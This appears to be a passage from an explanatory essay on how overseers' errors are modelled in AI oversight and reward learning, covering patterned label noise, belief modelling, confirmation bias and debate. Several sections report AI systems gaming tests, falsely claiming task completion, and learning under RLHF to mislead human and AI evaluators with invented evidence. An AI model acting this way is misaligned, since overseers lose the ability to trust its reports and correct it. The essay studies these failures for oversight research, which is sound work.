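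That calculation counts every difference in taste as an error. If Alice likes detailed summaries and the other three annotators like short ones, her answers lower the estimate of p even when she reports her own preference perfectly. Following the majority would give Alice short summaries.

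## When human errors are not random

Two overseers can have the same p and make very different mistakes. Suppose one clicks the wrong button on a random tenth of the commands she reviews. The other reads every command carefully but does not know that a certain option also deletes the backups, so she approves every command that uses it. Her error is systematic, meaning that it recurs on the same kind of case. If those commands make up a tenth of the total, both overseers have p = 0.9.

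The criticism that a fixed p is too simple combines several claims. Errors may depend on features of the case, on what the overseer believes she is seeing, or on known biases such as too much trust in a machine's answer. They may also change in response to the AI if its developers train it to win her approval. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and argue that researchers have barely examined how people make these judgments.

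### Errors that depend on the case

Methods for learning from unreliable answers usually assume that mistakes fall evenly on all comparisons. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when they don't. In their simulations, a teacher compares two recorded movements of a robot, and the chance of a wrong answer depends on features of the pair. They tried eight patterns of error:

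- similarity errors, on pairs of movements that resemble each other (two versions, with different measures of resemblance);
- magnitude errors, which are more likely when one movement involves much larger forces than the other;
- margin errors, on pairs to which the learning program currently gives nearly equal scores;
- hybrid errors, which combine the margin rule with similarity or magnitude (three versions);
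- adversarial errors, on the pairs where the learning program is least likely to detect them.

The experiments compared each error pattern with uniform errors, where every answer has the same chance of being flipped. The main learning program was RIME, which treats an answer as possibly wrong, and may reverse it, if its current reward function makes that answer very unlikely. The program had to make three simulated bodies walk or run while 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers were wrong.

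In 65 of the 96 comparisons, the program scored lower with patterned errors than with uniform errors at the same rate. The difference was largest on the running-cheetah task at a 40% error rate, where the average final score was 309 with uniform errors, 2 with margin errors and almost zero with a hybrid of margin and similarity errors. On three robot-arm tasks, patterned errors were harder in about four-fifths of the comparisons.

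The flip rate alone does not determine how much harm the errors do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons concern sharp turns, and 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about 90 of the answers about sharp turns are right, and the program can learn from the majority. If all the errors concern sharp turns, every answer about them is wrong, and collecting more answers only reinforces the mistake. Muslimani and colleagues' proof that wrong answers leave the best reward function unchanged does not apply in this second case, because it requires the chance of error to be below one half in every comparison.

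But uniform errors sometimes lowered the program's score more than other errors did. On a walking task with 20% wrong answers, the program scored 633 with uniform errors and higher with seven of the eight patterns. With 40% wrong answers, it scored 120 with uniform errors and 360 with one version of similarity errors. Li and colleagues explain that similar movements usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them matters little.

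The same effect appeared when AI models that can interpret images taught a program to balance a pole on a cart. The smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly about images that looked nearly alike. The program trained on its answers still scored −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained on answers with uniform errors at the same rate. With a larger model that was wrong 7% of the time, uniform errors did less harm, though this comparison rests on a single run.

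The main results are also uncertain. Li and colleagues averaged five runs, whose scores varied widely. For one type of hybrid error, they chose the mixture after trying several. Margin errors depend on the program's own current scores, which no human annotator would see. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that the pattern of errors matters than to the claim that real patterns are worse than uniform noise.

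A defender of the fixed rate could blame RIME, which was designed with uniform errors in mind. Results from three programs that do not treat wrong answers specially partly support this. RIME did not perform best in 94% of the cases on the cheetah task, and in 63% and 56% on the other two tasks. Li and colleagues suggest giving less weight to comparisons where a particular kind of error is likely, but a developer can do this only after learning which kind of error people make.

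### Errors that follow from what the overseer believes

A recurring mistake often has a cause, and knowing it would help a learning program interpret the person's answer. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but people approved because it appeared to be holding the ball.

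A program that assumes a fixed p can treat one such approval as a slip. But if most evaluators approve of the same video, the program will infer that people want the hand to hover. Adding more random noise to the model would only slow that inference.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes. If the program correctly models her as believing that the hand has grasped the ball, when it is only hovering, it can treat her mistaken approval as evidence that she wants the ball grasped.

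In their model, the evaluator cares about certain features of the robot's behaviour. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the value of each feature to her. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the actual strengths of the features, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the strengths she believes they have, then

true value = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + …

her score = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …

The program observes her scores. Given her beliefs as well, it can solve the equations for the values r and use them to calculate the true value of any behaviour.

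Suppose there are two features, grasping the ball and handling it gently, worth r₁ and r₂. The evaluator gives 10 to a video in which she wrongly believes she sees a gentle grasp, so r₁ + r₂ = 10. This score alone does not determine r₁, the value of a rough grasp. If she gives 6 to another video that she believes shows a rough grasp, then r₁ = 6 and r₂ = 4. The program can then assign 10 to a real gentle grasp and 0 to hovering, which has neither feature.

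Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the scores determine the value of every behaviour possible in the environment. If the robot had been unable to grasp roughly, the first score would have been enough, because the program would never have to assign a separate value to gentleness.

A developer will rarely know exactly which features an evaluator has in mind, but Lang and Forré prove that a more flexible belief model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and scores that the true one allows. They suggest building the flexible model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might contain the human's features in some translated form. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not tested this suggestion.

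The main difficulty is finding out what the evaluator believes. She might approve of the hovering hand because she thinks it grasped the ball, or because she likes watching a hand hover. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with false beliefs in place of a faulty planner. A developer could ask her what she saw, or show her the scene from another angle and check whether she still approves. Without such evidence, a detailed belief model can be as wrong as a fixed p, and the error may be harder to notice.

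### Confirmation bias

An overseer who already knows the AI's answer may look for reasons to agree with it. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tests how this tendency affects people who check an AI's answers to difficult questions.

In one study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an artificial language called Lojban. On their own, they were right 55% of the time. After questioning an AI model that they knew to be right most of the time, they were right 71% of the time. This was significantly below the AI's own 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

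In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. They read the AI's answer, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. Both groups were about as accurate as the AI, at 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

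A single p can mislead because it doesn't measure whether a person's errors coincide with the AI's. Someone who always agrees with an AI that is right 75% of the time would have a measured p of 0.75, but her approval gives no information about whether the AI is right. If another person is also right 75% of the time but makes her mistakes independently of the AI, the answers she approves are right 90% of the time. Her approval triples the odds that an answer is right, from 3:1 to 9:1.

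The participants were less passive than the person who always agrees. In the first study, talking with the AI typically multiplied the odds they gave its initial answer by 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. Some people caught the AI contradicting itself. Others read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation and were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

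Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions from the second study without AI help. On average they were right 73% of the time, about the same as the other groups. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of those freelancers. The group is too small to show that people do better without the AI's answer, but its scores suggest that an average p can hide large differences between individuals.

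Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple methods and two-way questions, and that some participants may have lacked motivation. The AI models date from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that could give people even more reason to trust the mistakes that remain.

### How wrong a model of people can be

If people's errors follow known biases, a learning program can try to model those biases, but it then depends on the model being accurate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much a small mistake in the model can distort what a program infers about someone's preferences.

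Their Theorem 2 shows that the distortion can be large in tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering a car. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, they construct a human whose true behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every situation, but whose preferences the program infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

The construction changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record. If the record contains a steering angle of 12.4 degrees, the human in the theorem is unusually likely to choose that angle, but not the angles next to it. This barely changes her overall behaviour, but it completely changes how the program should interpret the record. Hong and colleagues doubt that real people behave like this.

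Theorem 3 is more encouraging. Let D be the average difference between the true behaviour and the model, measured by a standard quantity called the KL divergence. Under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × D,

where c is a positive constant. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the error. In tests with simulated biases and with human players of a moon-landing game, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the inferred preferences.

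The theorem requires the logarithm of each choice probability to be a concave function of the preferences. A fixed p does not meet this condition. As someone comes to like chocolate more, the probability that she chooses it over vanilla stays at 1 − p until chocolate becomes her favourite, and then jumps to p. The guarantee therefore does not cover a p-rational person or a program that assumes one. The theorem also assumes that the data identify the preferences, so it does not help to choose between p and 1 − p.

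*Human irrationality* (2021) compares programs given a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with programs that always use the Boltzmann rule. Using the wrong model impaired the programs' inferences far more than the various kinds of irrationality did when they were modelled correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further away. A program that assumes she can see both infers that the distant reward is worth little more to her than the nearby one.

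A program that assumed a fixed p would make a similar mistake, because she would choose the nearby reward every time. But the experiment also counts against replacing p with a more detailed model too quickly, since a model of short-sightedness helps only if the person is short-sighted.

### Training an AI to win approval

A developer could avoid many of these problems by testing the overseer on the AI's actual outputs. The measured p would then reflect whatever features, beliefs and biases affected her answers in the test. It would stop being accurate if the AI's outputs changed.

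Suppose two overseers, Maria and Nora, each approve 90% of an AI's good outputs and 10% of its bad ones. Maria's errors are independent, so any bad output has a one in ten chance of passing. Nora always approves the tenth of bad outputs that have a flaw she does not know how to check for. A test would give both of them p = 0.9.

The developer now trains the AI by keeping the outputs that the overseer approves and teaching the next version to produce outputs in the same proportions as those it kept. The table shows what happens if the developer repeats this.

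| Rounds of training | Good outputs with Maria | Good outputs with Nora | Maria's p | Nora's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 89% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 78% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 55% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.04 |

After one round, the results are identical. With Maria, every round multiplies the odds of a good output by 9. With Nora, the only bad outputs left after the first round are those she cannot recognise. She approves all of them but still rejects a tenth of the good outputs, so further training slowly replaces good outputs with bad ones. Her judgment stays the same, but her p falls from 0.90 to 0.04 because she now sees different outputs.

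Real training is more complicated, and developers usually limit how far it can move a model from its starting point. They could also tell the two overseers apart before training by showing them each bad output twice. Maria would approve a bad output both times in 1% of cases, and Nora in 10%.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training AI systems that do safety research on human approval would concentrate the mistakes in that research among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems may make errors unlike those of people, so that reviewers don't know what to look for. The paper presents no experiment of its own, but it cites company reports that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of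 samples. Those figures show that recent models sometimes present failed work as successful, but not that training on approval caused it.

More direct evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with rewards that imitated human judgments, then asked people to check the models' answers. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text. In another, ten students had ten minutes to judge a computer program.

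Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, so their p fell from 0.57 to 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. On the programming task, p fell from 0.69 to 0.54. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

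Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people. But the experiment used small models that are now old, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. Experts with more time might have caught many of the errors, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about today's systems.

Two studies found a similar decline when the evaluator was an AI model. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a fixed evaluator scored proposals from a system in training. Early on, its judgment of whether a proposal deserved a positive or negative reward matched the measured results in 78% of cases, but this fell to 52% and then 43% as training continued. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the rewards the evaluator gave kept rising while the answers' accuracy collapsed, apparently because the model had learned to exploit the evaluator's tendency to agree. Human evaluators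 may have different weaknesses, but they too can become less accurate if training changes what they have to judge.

In that second experiment, accuracy did not collapse when 1% of the training questions came with known correct answers. The same remedy might work with human overseers wherever someone can establish the correct answer, but Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about judgments for which nobody can do so reliably.

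### A fixed p as a worst-case bound

A fixed p can still hold after these changes if it is a minimum instead of an average. Suppose that for every output the AI could produce, the overseer's chance of judging it correctly is at least p. Training may then shift the AI towards the outputs she is worst at judging, but it cannot push her success rate below p.

This also gives a safe rule for the off-switch game. The value of waiting depends on A, the share of the stakes that the overseer decides correctly. A is an average of her success rates across the possible cases, weighted by probability and stakes, so it is never below the lowest rate. If the lowest rate exceeds max(G, L) / (G + L), waiting is the best choice even if her reliability varies in ways the AI doesn't understand.

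Such a minimum is hard to establish. Nora's is zero because she always misses one flaw, and most people probably have some blind spot. A developer can't infer the minimum from an average over ordinary test questions. They could search for blind spots by having experts write deceptive test cases, or limit the AI to a few types of action that the overseer understands well.

A weaker guarantee holds if the AI's outputs do not change too much. If no kind of output becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the overseer's error rate can grow by at most a factor of k. An error rate of 10% in the test with k = 2 then guarantees a p of at least 0.8. After one round of training with Nora, the flaws she misses are exactly twice as common as before, and her p is 0.81.

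*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, looks for a form of debate that would tolerate systematic errors by the human. In debate, one AI argues for a claim, another argues against it, and a human answers the questions on which their dispute depends. The debaters can manage random errors by asking the human more often. If she is systematically wrong about a question, they have to find an argument that avoids it.

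The post assumes that the human is wrong about at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which ones. It therefore lets the AI opposing the claim replace her answers to any questions it chooses, up to that share. If both AIs have unlimited computing power, the claim wins only if some argument for it holds up no matter which answers the opponent replaces. An argument that depends on a single human judgment would fail, since the opponent could replace that judgment.

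The method has the same weakness as an average p. A person might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask her, but trained debaters might ask her almost nothing but those. The post notes this problem and distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those debaters end up asking. A reader also objected that all the questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny share of all questions, so the opponent could replace every answer that mattered.

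Another reader asked how anyone could measure the share of wrong answers if nobody knows the right ones. One reply was that a team with more time and expertise could check a sample, if the developer knows which questions to sample. Another was to increase the number of answers the opponent may replace until the AI can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. The respondent conceded that this is not ideal, because it sets the number by what the AI needs rather than by how often people are wrong.

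More detailed models of the overseer also take more data to estimate. If ten yes-or-no features might affect her judgment, there are 1,024 kinds of case. Estimating a separate p for each kind, with 100 checked answers per kind, would take more than 100,000 answers. A developer can reduce that number by assuming that the features act independently, but that assumption may be wrong. A model with a fixed p has only one number to estimate, and its omissions are easy to see.

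The simple model is still reasonable for accidental slips, such as pressing the wrong button, and for showing in principle why an AI might defer to a fallible person. Simulated annotators with a fixed flip rate are still useful for a first test of a learning method, but Li and colleagues' results show that the method should also be tested on patterned errors. A uniform flip rate also preserves the ranking of finished models, but only if people judge all of them equally well. Wen and colleagues' evaluators would have ranked the trained models above the untrained ones, even though training had made the answers more convincing but hardly more correct. A developer who trains an AI on an overseer's approval therefore has to measure the overseer's p again on the new outputs, using correct answers from a source that the training did not use.
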